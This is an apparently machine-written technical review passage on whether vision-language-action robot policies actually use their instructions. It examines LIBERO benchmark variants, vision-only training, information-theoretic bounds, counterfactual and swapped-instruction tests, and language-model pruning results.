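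Newer policies exceed it. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports scores on the language tasks of 89.07% for Cosmos Policy and 83.88% for GR00T N1.7. If those tests used the same mix of tasks, then even with perfect scores on the other three suites, Cosmos Policy must have completed at least 59% of the Goal tasks and GR00T N1.7 about 40%, which neither could have done without using the instruction. Their ranking is a less reliable measure of how well they handle language, because it reverses on LIBERO-Para, where GR00T N1.7 scored 74.26% and Cosmos Policy scored 70.50%.

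## LangForce: policies trained without any instruction

The main weakness of blank-instruction tests is that the empty string is unfamiliar to the policy. Training a policy without instructions avoids this problem, and the success rate of such a vision-only policy shows how much of a benchmark can be learned from the scene alone. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained three of these policies and concluded that standard training often produces robots that ignore language. Their results show convincingly that a policy can infer the task from many scenes without an instruction, but they are much weaker evidence that policies trained in the usual way ignore language.

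### Three training runs on images alone

All three runs used the same design, which connects Qwen3-VL, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, to an action network like the one in NVIDIA's GR00T models. Lian and colleagues hid the instruction during training and compared the results with those of the same design trained with instructions.

The first run used RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen in which a humanoid robot performs 24 tabletop tasks, such as putting a can in a drawer and closing it. The vision-only policy succeeded in 44.6% of episodes, compared with 47.8% for the policy given instructions. Each policy made 50 attempts per task, or 1,200 in total, so the gap could be due to chance.

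The averages are close, but results on some individual tasks differ widely in both directions. The vision-only policy did better on ten of the 24 tasks, including putting a bottle in a cabinet (70% against 46%). But it moved an object from a plate to a bowl in only 26% of attempts, against 60% with instructions. Some of these tasks may therefore depend on the instruction. The comparison is also slightly inexact, because Lian and colleagues took the 47.8% from the published results of starVLA, the software project whose code they used.

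For the second run, they trained one policy on all four LIBERO suites and tested it in 500 episodes per suite. The table compares its success rates, in per cent, with those that *When Vision Overrides Language* reports for policies trained with instructions but tested without them.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues, with instructions | 97.8 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 92.0 |
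| Lian and colleagues, trained without | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, deleted at test time | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0.5, deleted at test time | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| π0, deleted at test time | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |

A policy that never received an instruction averages 71.4% on LIBERO. Its results closely track how clearly each scene indicates the task. It lost nothing on Object, and on Goal it scored what random guessing among ten tasks would give. On Spatial it lost only 7.6 points, although picking one of the two bowls at random would have halved its success. On Long it lost six points, while a policy that could not tell apart the two tasks that share a scene would lose about nine.

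Without its instruction, OpenVLA-OFT scores within seven points of the vision-only policy on every suite, as expected if it had come to rely on the scene wherever the scene was enough. Here it loses 9.5 points on Long and 87.9 on Goal when the instruction is removed, which supports the doubt about the claim in LIBERO-Plus that blank instructions hurt this policy significantly only on Long.

π0 is quite different. It succeeded in only 26.8% of Object episodes, although the vision-only policy shows that the scene contains all the information needed. Either the missing text disrupted π0, or π0 had learned to take its target from the sentence. In neither case had it become a vision-only policy. The networks differ in design, so small differences between the rows mean little, but this one is more than 70 points.

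The third run used recordings of real robots from two large collections, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal. The vision-only policy reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the policy trained with instructions. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, although the first is over 60% higher. A loss of this kind also doesn't translate directly into success. They tested both policies in SimplerEnv, a simulator with tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. The vision-only policy succeeded in almost no episodes, while the policy with instructions succeeded in 55.2%.

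LangForce takes the near-zero score as the key evidence that policies learn a visual shortcut that fails in unfamiliar surroundings. However, the vision-only policy in SimplerEnv had both unfamiliar scenes and no instruction, and the test doesn't separate their effects. The result for the policy trained with instructions is more informative, because it saw the same unfamiliar images and still succeeded more than half the time. If ordinary training had taught it to ignore language, it should have failed both there and on Goal, where it scored 97.4%. The three runs therefore show what a policy can do from the scene alone. None of them changed the instructions given to an ordinary policy, which is necessary to find out what such a policy has learned.

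### Why imitation may give no reason to read

Lian and colleagues explain the shortcut by the way people collect robot data. An operator usually repeats one task many times in a fixed scene, so a cabinet in view almost always goes with "open the cabinet". Let v be what the robot sees, l the instruction and a the action. The probability that a and l occur together in scene v can be written in two ways:

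p(a | v) · p(l | a, v) = p(l | v) · π(a | v, l)

Dividing both sides by p(l | v) gives Bayes' rule for the policy:

π(a | v, l) = p(a | v) · [p(l | a, v) / p(l | v)]

The factor p(a | v) is the vision-only prior, or how often each action occurs in this scene regardless of the instruction. The fraction is the probability of the instruction given the scene and the action, divided by its probability given the scene alone. It is above 1 for actions that fit the instruction and below 1 for actions that don't.

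If every demonstration in a scene has the same instruction, then p(l | v) = 1. The scene already determines the instruction, so knowing the action as well changes nothing, and p(l | a, v) = 1 too. The fraction p(l | a, v) / p(l | v) therefore equals 1 for every recorded action, and the policy reduces to the prior, π(a | v, l) = p(a | v).

The logarithm of the fraction, averaged over the data, is the conditional mutual information between instruction and action. This is the amount that one of them reveals about the other when the scene is already known:

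I(l; a | v) = H(l | v) − H(l | a, v) ≤ H(l | v)

The inequality holds because an uncertainty cannot be negative. An action cannot reveal more about the instruction than the scene left open.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, had already worked out what this means for training. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action, the best possible average loss is H(a | v, l) with the instruction and H(a | v) without it. The difference between the two is exactly the mutual information:

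H(a | v) − H(a | v, l) = I(l; a | v) ≤ H(l | v)

If the scene leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about the instruction, a policy that never receives the instruction can come within ε of the best loss. Xu and colleagues expect ε to be small in most robot datasets, because each recording has many frames but only one instruction, and similar-looking frames seldom have different instructions.

OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 use other losses, so the bound in bits does not apply to them exactly. *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) reaches a similar result that also covers the flow-matching loss of π0 and π0.5. Ignoring the instruction does not increase the loss when the task can already be inferred from the robot's state, including in the later part of an episode in a scene with many tasks.

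### One scene with two tasks

In a hypothetical scene with a bowl, a stove and a drawer, demonstrators carry the bowl to the stove or the drawer, always as instructed. To keep the arithmetic simple, each episode is treated as a single choice between the two destinations. The table compares a dataset where the two instructions are equally common with one where 99 in 100 instructions name the stove.

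| | 50/50 | 99/1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for moving to the stove | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Prior for moving to the drawer | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Fraction for the stove move when the instruction names the stove | 2 | 1.01 |
| Fraction for the drawer move when the instruction names the drawer | 2 | 100 |
| Cost of ignoring the instruction, in bits per choice | 1 | 0.08 |

Multiplying each prior by its fraction gives 1 because the demonstrators always obey the instruction. In the 50/50 dataset, the instruction doubles the probability of the right move, so a policy that ignores it incurs one extra bit of loss per choice and can't exceed 50% success.

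In the 99/1 dataset, the stove instruction adds little information, and the average penalty for ignoring language falls to a twelfth of what it was. More than four-fifths of the remaining penalty comes from the one episode in a hundred that asks for the drawer. A policy that always goes to the stove succeeds 99% of the time if the test uses the same mix of instructions as the training data. If the test asks for each task equally often, the policy succeeds only 50% of the time because it never goes to the drawer.

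The approximation π(a | v, l) ≈ p(a | v) is therefore very accurate for the common instruction but off by a factor of 100 for the rare one. If the data contain no drawer episodes, the formula is undefined for the drawer instruction, because the numerator and denominator are both zero.

### From a cheap shortcut to an actual one

That last case arises in a swapped-instruction test on Object, where a network that identifies the target by the arrangement has the same low training loss as one that identifies it by the sentence. The mathematics shows that training does not require the model to depend on language beyond what the scene provides, but not that such a dependence can't form. Lian and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that the missing information theoretically prevents the model from learning any such dependence. π0's collapse on Object without its instruction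 suggests that one can form.

Something other than the loss must therefore determine which of the two solutions training reaches. *APT* (2026) repeats the bound and adds that a vision-only policy is simpler, so an action network trained from random starting values tends towards it. This is a plausible assumption, but it does not follow from the bound. A pretrained language model might instead make training favour the solution that uses the instruction, and Xie and Alanwar found that a policy still followed its instructions when a coloured square in every training image identified the task. However, *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that visual features correlated with the task pull a network's internal representation of the action towards the shortcut in its early layers, and that models differ in whether later layers correct this.

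Lian and colleagues also tried to measure the collapse directly by estimating H(l | v) on Goal, using how poorly each policy's language model predicted the instruction from the image over 40,000 samples. The ordinary policy scored 8.51 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits, and a token is a word or part of one), and the policy trained with their remedy scored 9.47. They read the lower figure as a sign that the ordinary policy was overconfident about the task. But identifying one of ten equally likely instructions takes only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats for the whole sentence, so a good predictor would score less than one nat per token. Both language models were very bad at predicting these instructions, and neither score is a usable estimate of the uncertainty about the task.

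LangForce trains the network both with and without access to the instruction. It rewards internal action representations that make the instruction easier to predict than it is from the image alone. This training raised the success rate on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%.

### Removing half of the language model

If a policy can infer so much from LIBERO's scenes, and there are only forty fixed instructions, it should need very little of its language model to succeed there. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Drop-Then-Recovery*. The language model in OpenVLA-OFT is a stack of 32 blocks, each of which adds a correction to the vectors it receives from the block below. Sun and colleagues deleted every other block, so that the vectors passed unchanged to the next remaining one, and then fine-tuned the smaller network on all four suites. They trained the full network for the same number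 of steps with the same batch size. They also tried keeping only the first and last language blocks and, for comparison, deleting half the blocks of the image encoders. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 97.2 | 98.4 | 95.6 | 88.6 | 95.0 |
| Half the language blocks | 99.0 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 96.4 | 98.3 |
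| Two language blocks | 97.2 | 99.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 95.1 |
| Half the vision blocks | 82.6 | 99.0 | 77.2 | 76.8 | 83.9 |

The rise from 95.0% to 98.3% is probably partly due to the short training. The full network's 95.0% is below the 97.1% that Kim and colleagues reported for OpenVLA-OFT, and the smaller network gained most on Long, where the full one had the most room to improve. But three other policies, including π0.5, also matched or exceeded their full versions on average with half their language blocks removed.

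The smaller OpenVLA-OFT network still receives instructions and must use them, because it completes 97.8% of the Goal tasks, while a policy without instructions completes about 10%. Even with only two blocks, it completes 95.4%. These results show that LIBERO requires little language understanding. Telling forty familiar sentences apart takes at most log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits, and a network can do that without understanding much English.

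The fine-tuning afterwards also limits what the experiment can show about the original network, because the remaining blocks can learn to do the work of the missing ones. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues removed eight blocks from a finished OpenVLA-OFT without retraining it, and success on Goal fell from 98% to 18% over 50 episodes, so the finished policy had relied on blocks that a retrained one can do without.

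The language blocks also process the image patches, so deleting one removes general computing capacity as well. The tests on LIBERO-Plus also suggest this. Removing half of π0.5's language blocks lowered its success rate by 5.1 points with reworded instructions (from 70.9% to 65.8%), but by 10.6 points with altered robot starting poses (from 60.3% to 49.7%).

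## LIBERO-CF and related tests: asking for something else in a familiar scene

A vision-only policy shows what a network can do from the scene alone. To test whether a policy that receives instructions also acts from the scene alone, a tester can ask for a new task in a scene that was always paired with one task in training. *When Vision Overrides Language* did this in February 2026 with a benchmark called LIBERO-CF, where "CF" stands for "counterfactual". Each instruction asks for a task that the robot could physically do in the scene but that the policy rarely or never saw done there in training.

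### Touching the target and finishing the task

LIBERO-CF has 50 tasks in four suites:

- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only background in the original scenes.
- CF-Object (10 tasks) names a different object to fetch.
- CF-Long (10 tasks) gives instructions with several stages and new targets.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks) adds objects that never appeared in the policy's LIBERO training.

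Each policy attempts each task 50 times. The benchmark measures language following by the "grounding rate", the share of attempts in which the gripper touches the named object, and task success by the share in which the robot completes the new task. It also calculates both rates for the scene's original task. When Fei and colleagues replaced the goal in LIBERO-Plus, they scored only the new task and relied on a few recorded episodes to show what the robot did instead. The table gives percentages averaged over the four suites.

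| Policy | Touched the newly named target | Completed the new task | Touched the trained target | Completed the scene's own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 13.8 | 56.1 | 39.3 |

OpenVLA-OFT almost always did the task it had learned in the scene, and in those episodes the instruction clearly did not set its goal. The other three policies also usually went for the trained target, but sometimes they reached the object named in the instruction and then failed to finish the task. They touched that object about two or three times as often as they completed the task with it.

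Contact is a lenient measure because a gripper can brush against one object on its way to another, so one episode can count for both targets. On CF-Long, π0.5 touched the named target in 51.6% of episodes and the trained one in 58.4%, which total more than 100% because some episodes counted for both.

The averages also hide large differences between suites. On CF-Spatial, π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of episodes and the trained one in 37.1%. On CF-Long, X-VLA completed the new task in 47.6% of episodes and the scene's own task in 9.1%. The paper's remark that X-VLA fails in much the same way as the others therefore does not hold for that suite. On CF-Object, no policy completed more than 5.8% of the new tasks. LIBERO-CF has no separate suite for Goal, where policies need the instruction even in ordinary tests, so its results apply mainly to scenes that had a single task in training.

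### The pull of the trained object

The paper also mapped where π0.5 closed its gripper in CF-Spatial scenes, using 50 trials. With the trained instruction, the grasps cluster tightly around the trained object. With a blank instruction, they still centre mainly on it. With a new instruction, they spread out, some around the named object and some around the trained one. The trained object is therefore π0.5's default target in these scenes, but a new instruction redirects some of the grasps.

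A further test removed the trained object from the CF-Spatial scenes and kept the new instructions. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Policy | Touched named target, trained object present | Touched named target, trained object removed | Completed new task, trained object present | Completed new task, trained object removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8 | 31.9 | 1.1 | 14.4 |
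| π0 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 34.4 | 51.1 |
| π0.5 | 39.3 | 68.5 | 24.4 | 54.4 |

With the trained object removed, π0 reached the named object nearly every time but finished the task only about half the time, so much of its remaining failure is in carrying out the task. OpenVLA-OFT still missed the named object in two-thirds of episodes, so competition from the trained object cannot be its only problem. Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to language, since a robot that reaches for whatever is left on the table would touch the named object more often too. Running the same scenes with blank instructions would have measured how much.

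The paper's remedy amplifies the effect of the instruction, much as Zhan and colleagues' method does. It raised π0.5's average success rate on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7%.

### Renaming the target in LIBERO-Object

Some LIBERO-CF tasks involve objects that the policy has never picked up, so it may fail because it lacks the skill. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by using only Object scenes and replacing the target's name with that of another object on the table. All the objects were within reach and appeared in the training data.

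They tested two VLA policies and two "world-action models", Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict video of the scene as well as actions. They report that 86.5% to 98.3% of trials were "directed" toward the original target, meaning that the robot made a committed approach to the object or tried to manipulate it. The robot did not have to grasp the object, and they scored completion separately. The table gives both measures as percentages.

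| Policy | Directed at the original target | Directed at the named object | Completed with the original target | Completed with the named object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 98.3 | 0.5 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.5 | 1.3 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| LingBot-VA | 96.3 | 1.8 | 84.4 | 1.3 |
| π0.5 | 86.5 | 13.0 | 69.5 | 11.5 |

The new name did not determine which object the robots targeted, and clumsy execution can't explain these results. If the robots had read the new name but failed to carry out the request, they would have targeted the named object without success in many trials, and they hardly ever did.

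GR00T N1.7 and LingBot-VA evidently depend on a familiar kind of sentence, even though the name in it hardly affects which object they fetch. In the same suite, when Jiang and colleagues gave GR00T N1.7 a random sentence, such as one about a purple lamp, it completed the original task in only 52.8% of episodes, compared with 90.9% after a change of target name. LingBot-VA's rate fell to 49.2% with random sentences.

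Li and colleagues got different results from a very similar test in *ManipScope*. They changed the instruction in Object scenes to name a different object, then recorded which object π0.5 and a policy from the StarVLA project moved first. They point out that the original target is always in one of two places across the ten Object tasks. When the newly named object was in the other of those two places, π0.5 moved it first in 99 of 100 runs and the StarVLA policy in all 100. When it was anywhere else, π0.5 moved it first in 49 of 400 runs and the StarVLA policy in none.

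In most of the runs with the named object elsewhere (295 for π0.5 and 391 for StarVLA), the robot went to where that object had stood in its own training task. Both policies seem to have learned the object's name as a location. When told to fetch the ketchup, for example, the robot goes to where the ketchup used to be and takes whatever is there now. The robot failed to follow the instruction, but the instruction still determined where it went.

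The two sets of results for π0.5 disagree. Across all renamed targets, it chose the named object in 148 of 500 *ManipScope* runs (30%), compared with 13.0% in the test by Jiang and colleagues. At most 70% of the *ManipScope* runs can have gone to the original target, compared with 86.5% in the other test. Differences in scoring or in the trained weights may explain the gap. Learned locations are unlikely to explain the results for the other three policies that Jiang and colleagues tested. If they did, some of the names should have sent the robot to the other target place, but at least 96% of trials went to the original target.

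### Untrained tasks in a fixed layout

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) added 59 new tasks to the layouts of Spatial, Object and Goal and checked in the simulator that each was physically possible. Over 20 episodes per task, π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of episodes on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones, where success depended heavily on what had changed.

| What changed | New tasks | π0.5 success (%) |
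|---|---|---|
| The object to move | 38 | 29.3 |
| The destination | 13 | 0.0 |
| Which of two identical bowls | 5 | 11.0 |
| The action (opening a drawer instead) | 3 | 31.7 |

Hou and Zhao conclude from the zero success rate that π0.5 almost completely ignores words for destinations. But twelve of the thirteen destination tasks were in Spatial scenes, where every demonstration ended at the plate. In Goal, the same policy has to distinguish putting the wine bottle on the rack from putting it on the cabinet, and it succeeded in 97% of the original episodes there. It can therefore use destination words when training required it. The Spatial result shows only that it never delivered an object to an unfamiliar destination in those scenes. Because LangGap scores only success, a failure may mean that the policy ignored the instruction or that it could not carry it out.

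The choice of new tasks also affects the scores. In Object, π0.5 fetched the newly named object in 37.7% of episodes, over three times the completion rate that Jiang and colleagues found. LangGap includes 22 of the 50 possible replacements. If these favour objects in one of the two usual target places, *ManipScope* would predict a higher score.

Extra training gives some idea of which explanation applies. Hou and Zhao fine-tuned π0.5 on scripted demonstrations of the new tasks and tested it on those same tasks.

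| Training tasks | New tasks tested | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | 1 | 3.75 | 90.0 |
| 5 new, 1 original | 5 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| 5 new, 40 original | 5 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 16 new | 16 | 26.2 | 6.2 |
| 16 new, 40 original | 16 | 26.2 | 27.5 |

The abstract describes the single-task gain as "0% to 90%", but the starting rate in the results is 3.75%. After 56 demonstrations the policy could do the new task, so it was capable of the movement. This doesn't show that it had learned to follow the instruction, because with only one task in training it could succeed without using the instruction.

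Five new tasks are a better test. The policy had about as many demonstrations per task as before and ten times as many training steps, yet it succeeded only 28% of the time. This suggests that choosing among tasks, or learning them together, was harder than learning one movement. Adding the 40 original tasks to the training data lowered the success rate to 4%, as one would expect if the many demonstrations of the usual task in each scene made the policy default to that task again. But each rate comes from only 50 episodes, and nobody recorded what the robot did when it failed.

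Ignored instructions alone cannot explain the result of the run with 16 new tasks. The tasks came from three suites, so they used at least three layouts. A policy that could carry out every task but ignored language would still do the right one in each layout some of the time, and would average at least three successes in sixteen, or 19%. The trained policy succeeded 6.2% of the time, even with about 150 demonstrations per task, so it must also have failed to learn many of the movements.

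### When skill is not the problem

*ManipScope* more cleanly separates failure to follow instructions from lack of skill, using a simulated robot with two arms. Nine of ten policies completed at least nine of the ten relevant training tasks in 70% or more of episodes, so they had most of the necessary skills. Li and colleagues then replayed identical starting scenes, naming a different object each time. The ten policies moved the right object first under every instruction in only 3.9% of 1,000 starting scenes, compared with the 16% expected from choosing at random. An agent built on GPT-6, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, succeeded in 88% of the 50 scenes it attempted, so the requests were clear enough to follow.

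The policies did worse than chance because each tended to prefer the same object whatever the instruction named. In unmodified training scenes with a red, a green and a blue block, five of six policies were asked for the blue block in 100 runs and never moved it first. They moved the red block first in 99 of those runs, as in all the training demonstrations. The sixth policy, π0.5, learned from the same demonstrations but moved the blue block first in 15 of 20 runs. Scenes with a fixed order of objects therefore encourage a default choice but don't always produce one.

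### Instructions that contradict the scene

*Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) takes the opposite approach with ICBench, a benchmark that changes a few words so that nothing in the scene satisfies the instruction. The black bowl is described as "white", the plate is described as "black", both changes are made at once, or the wine bottle has to go "under" the cabinet instead of on it. ICBench keeps the original success check, so a high score means that the robot often completed the original task despite the contradiction. The table shows the success rate with normal instructions, then the average over the four contradictions, in per cent.

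| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 96.8 → 92.2 | 98.8 → 93.5 | 95.8 → 84.8 |
| π0.5 | 97.4 → 97.0 | 98.4 → 92.8 | 97.6 → 93.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 → 95.7 | 98.4 → 98.4 | 98.0 → 96.2 |

The largest effect was on π0 in Goal, where an impossible spatial relation lowered success to 76.4%.

The Goal results show something narrower than "linguistic blindness", as Zhang and colleagues call it. OpenVLA-OFT completed the original Goal task in 96.2% of episodes, far above chance, so it must have identified the task from the rest of the instruction and ignored the word that made the request impossible. When Jiang and colleagues replaced many of the nouns in Goal instructions with random ones such as "volcano", π0.5 still completed the original task in 81.5% of episodes. They did not replace "stove" or "wine", so the remaining words were often enough to identify the task.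 Both results fit a policy that matches an instruction to the most similar one it learned.

Carrying on is also a reasonable response to some of the contradictions. If asked for the white bowl when there is only a black one, many people would hand over the black one. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) also point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that training never taught the policies to stop. In their test on Goal, two versions of GR00T N1.7 completed one of the scene's tasks in 61% to 73% of episodes when the instruction asked for an impossible action.

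In ICBench, by contrast, failure counts in the policy's favor. Zhang and colleagues measure language use by how far success drops when the instruction is contradictory, so a policy that failed because of an unusual word would get the same credit as one that recognized the contradiction. The 19-point drop for π0 in Goal could reflect either.

### The same requests to real robots

There is less evidence from real robots, and training differs between the studies. Zhang and colleagues tested π0 on a Franka arm with one task, placing a blue cube in an open drawer. They report that π0 "frequently" completed the task under contradictory instructions, but give no count.

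Jiang and colleagues repeated their renaming test on a real arm with six layouts of the same six objects. π0.5 headed for the original target in 80.8% of trials and for the named object in 10.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%. The preference for the trained target therefore also occurs outside LIBERO's simulator.

π0.5 followed instructions much more often on the Franka arm in *When Vision Overrides Language*. Each scene had one main task with 20 demonstrations and two alternatives with one demonstration each, or none if the objects were new. The researchers gave each instruction ten times and moved the objects between trials. The table combines the two alternatives in each scene, for a total of 20 trials per scene.

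| Scene (main task first) | Attempted the requested task | Completed the requested task | Attempted the main task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the Coke, Sprite or Fanta | 19 | 12 | 1 |
| Pick up the tape, mustard or Pringles | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Pick up the middle, left or right cup | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| Pick up the corn can on the table, on the plate or in the bowl | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| Stack the cups, or put one on the plate or in the basket | 17 | 4 | 1 |
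| Pick up the cup, or an unfamiliar cube or basketball | 13 | 11 | 4 |
| Pour the Coke, Sprite or Fanta into a cup | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| Apple then banana on the tray, the reverse, or only the apple | 8 | 7 | 12 |

Over 160 trials, π0.5 attempted the requested task in 104 and the main task in 41. In the remaining 15 it did something else or made no clear attempt. It was best at distinguishing drinks cans and worst at distinguishing identical cups by position. When told to put only the apple on the tray, it then added the banana in eight of ten trials, which looks like it was completing a learned sequence. On the basket task, it attempted what was asked in all ten trials but completed it in only two, so it used the instruction but lacked the skill.

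Some wrong choices were not a return to the main task. When π0.5 failed to go for the cube, it reached for the equally unfamiliar basketball three times and for the trained cup once. With the corn cans, all seven wrong choices were between the plate and the bowl.

Having only one demonstration per alternative task may explain part of the contrast with the other tests. The researchers varied the number of demonstrations for four of the alternatives: the left cup, the right cup, the plate and the basket. π0.5 completed 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations, 8 with one per task and 22 with two, although the main task still had ten times as many demonstrations. A demonstration both teaches the movement and shows that the scene can go with more than one instruction, so it is unclear from these counts which of the two the policy had been missing.

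## The wrong-instruction probe: how much success needs the instruction

Scoring only tasks that a policy already does well keeps a lack of skill out of the result. Li and colleagues did this in October 2026 with their "wrong-instruction probe", a swapped-instruction test that keeps the original success check. It measures how much of a policy's ordinary success depends on receiving the right instruction. Across three policies and four LIBERO suites, the results range from almost no dependence on the instruction to complete dependence.

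### Why the wrong instruction is a real sentence

The probe gives the policy the instruction for task i + 5, returning to task 1 after task 10. The scene, starting positions and success check stay those of task i. Each policy also runs from the same starting positions with the right instruction, so both scores cover equally hard episodes. If the robot completes task i with the wrong instruction, it did not need the right one to do so.

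Li and colleagues prefer a real sentence to the blank instruction Fei and colleagues used, because even a policy that normally uses language may fall back on a default task when the text is unusable.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, had made a more general version of this objection. They studied models whose input has two parts, such as a passage and a question about it. Removing one part of a trained model's input may show how much the model relied on that part, or only how it behaves on input unlike its training data. They therefore replaced the part with the corresponding part of another example and counted how often the model's prediction changed.

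An uninformative sentence, like an empty string, may lower a policy's success rate partly because the text is unfamiliar. When Zhan and colleagues replaced every LIBERO instruction with a generic command such as "do something", π0 succeeded in 43.4% of Object episodes. A version of π0 with their remedy succeeded in 96.2% with the same kind of command.

The policy saw the swapped instructions in training, but it saw them with the same scene only in Goal.

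The wrong-instruction probe differs from goal replacement only in the scoring. It measures whether the policy can still complete the original task without the original instruction, rather than whether it can carry out the new instruction.

### Language share in twelve cases

Li and colleagues express the result as the language share, the fraction of a policy's success that it loses under the wrong instruction:

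language share = (correct − wrong) / correct

The share of a policy's success that needs the instruction is (correct − wrong) / correct, where "correct" and "wrong" are the success rates with the right and the wrong instruction. Base OpenVLA, the original version of that policy, completed 85.6% of Spatial episodes with the right instruction and 2.4% with the wrong one, so its share is (85.6 − 2.4) / 85.6, or 97%. Dividing by the correct rate makes policies of unequal skill comparable. On Long, base OpenVLA loses only 55 points, but its share is 100% because its success rate falls to zero.

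The table gives success rates and shares in per cent, with 95% intervals for the shares. Each rate comes from 250 episodes, except in the Long tests and π0.5's Object test, where each comes from 100.

| Policy | Suite | Right instruction | Wrong instruction | Language share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | 96.8 | 74.4 | 23 (17–29) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 98.0 | 96.4 | 2 (0–3) |
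| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100 (100–100) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 95.0 | 87.0 | 8 (2–16) |
| Base OpenVLA | Spatial | 85.6 | 2.4 | 97 (95–99) |
| Base OpenVLA | Object | 87.6 | 1.2 | 99 (97–100) |
| Base OpenVLA | Goal | 76.0 | 0.0 | 100 (100–100) |
| Base OpenVLA | Long | 55.0 | 0.0 | 100 (100–100) |
| π0.5 | Spatial | 98.8 | 72.4 | 27 (21–32) |
| π0.5 | Object | 98.0 | 32.0 | 67 (58–77) |
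| π0.5 | Goal | 97.2 | 0.0 | 100 (100–100) |
| π0.5 | Long | 95.0 | 58.0 | 39 (28–50) |

On Object, the wrong instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only 1.6 points, which is no larger than some differences between repeated runs of an identical test. Leaving out the four tasks whose wrong instruction names an absent object lowers the share of success that needs the instruction to 1%.

On Goal, every policy scored zero. A policy that followed its instructions perfectly would also score zero, because it would carry out the instructed task while the simulator checked for a different one. LIBERO-Plus concludes that such policies behave like "Vision-Action" models. That conclusion therefore fits OpenVLA-OFT on Object but is wrong for it on Goal. An average over the four suites would give OpenVLA-OFT a share of 34% and hide this difference.

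Li and colleagues write that the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights, can ignore language on one suite and need it on another. π0.5 is a good example because, with a single set of weights, the share of its success that needs the instruction is 27% on Spatial and 100% on Goal. OpenVLA-OFT is a poor example because they tested a separate version for each suite, and the version trained only on Object may never have needed the instruction during training.

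*MESA* (2026), a later benchmark, varies the objects and their positions widely between episodes, which should keep the scene from predicting the task. It reports that π0.5, when given randomly drawn instructions, succeeded only if the instruction happened to be the right one.

Shares also vary greatly between tasks in the same suite. For OpenVLA-OFT on Spatial, they range from −14% to 83%. A negative share means the robot did better with the wrong instruction, which can happen by chance with 25 episodes per task.

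For π0.5 on Object, the range is 0% to 100%, and the average of 67% may depend on which instructions the probe pairs. *ManipScope* found that π0.5 often treats an object's name as the place where that object stood in training. If so, a wrong name would still lead it to the scene's original target when the two objects usually stood in the same place, and away from it otherwise. The pairing may also help explain why π0.5 completed the original task in 32.0% of trials here, but in 69.5% when Jiang and colleagues renamed the target in the same suite.

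### Why the share is an upper bound

A wrong instruction withholds information and can also send the robot to something else. The share counts both effects, so it is an upper bound on how much of the success needs the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* tested policies with no instruction at all, and a comparison with those results gives a rough estimate of the second effect. The figures are success rates in per cent.

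| Policy and instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, wrong | 74.4 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 87.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, none | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0.5, wrong | 72.4 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 58.0 |
| π0.5, none | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |

On Goal, a policy does the right task by coincidence about one time in ten without an instruction, but never with the wrong one. The share of success that needs the instruction is therefore about 90% when measured without an instruction and 100% when measured with the wrong one. The gap is much wider for π0.5 on Object, where the corresponding shares are about 42% and 67%. These comparisons are approximate because the two studies ran separate tests and used different versions of OpenVLA-OFT.

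The vision-only policy that Lian and colleagues trained reached 90.2% on Spatial, so a policy that ignores its instruction can do better than the 74% OpenVLA-OFT reached with the wrong instruction. Li and colleagues interpret that 74% as the success rate such a policy can achieve, but OpenVLA-OFT probably lost some episodes because it responded to the wrong instruction.

The share describes what a particular policy came to depend on in training, so a high share doesn't mean that the task itself requires language. Base OpenVLA has a share of 99% in the Object suite, yet the vision-only policy completed 99.6% of episodes there.

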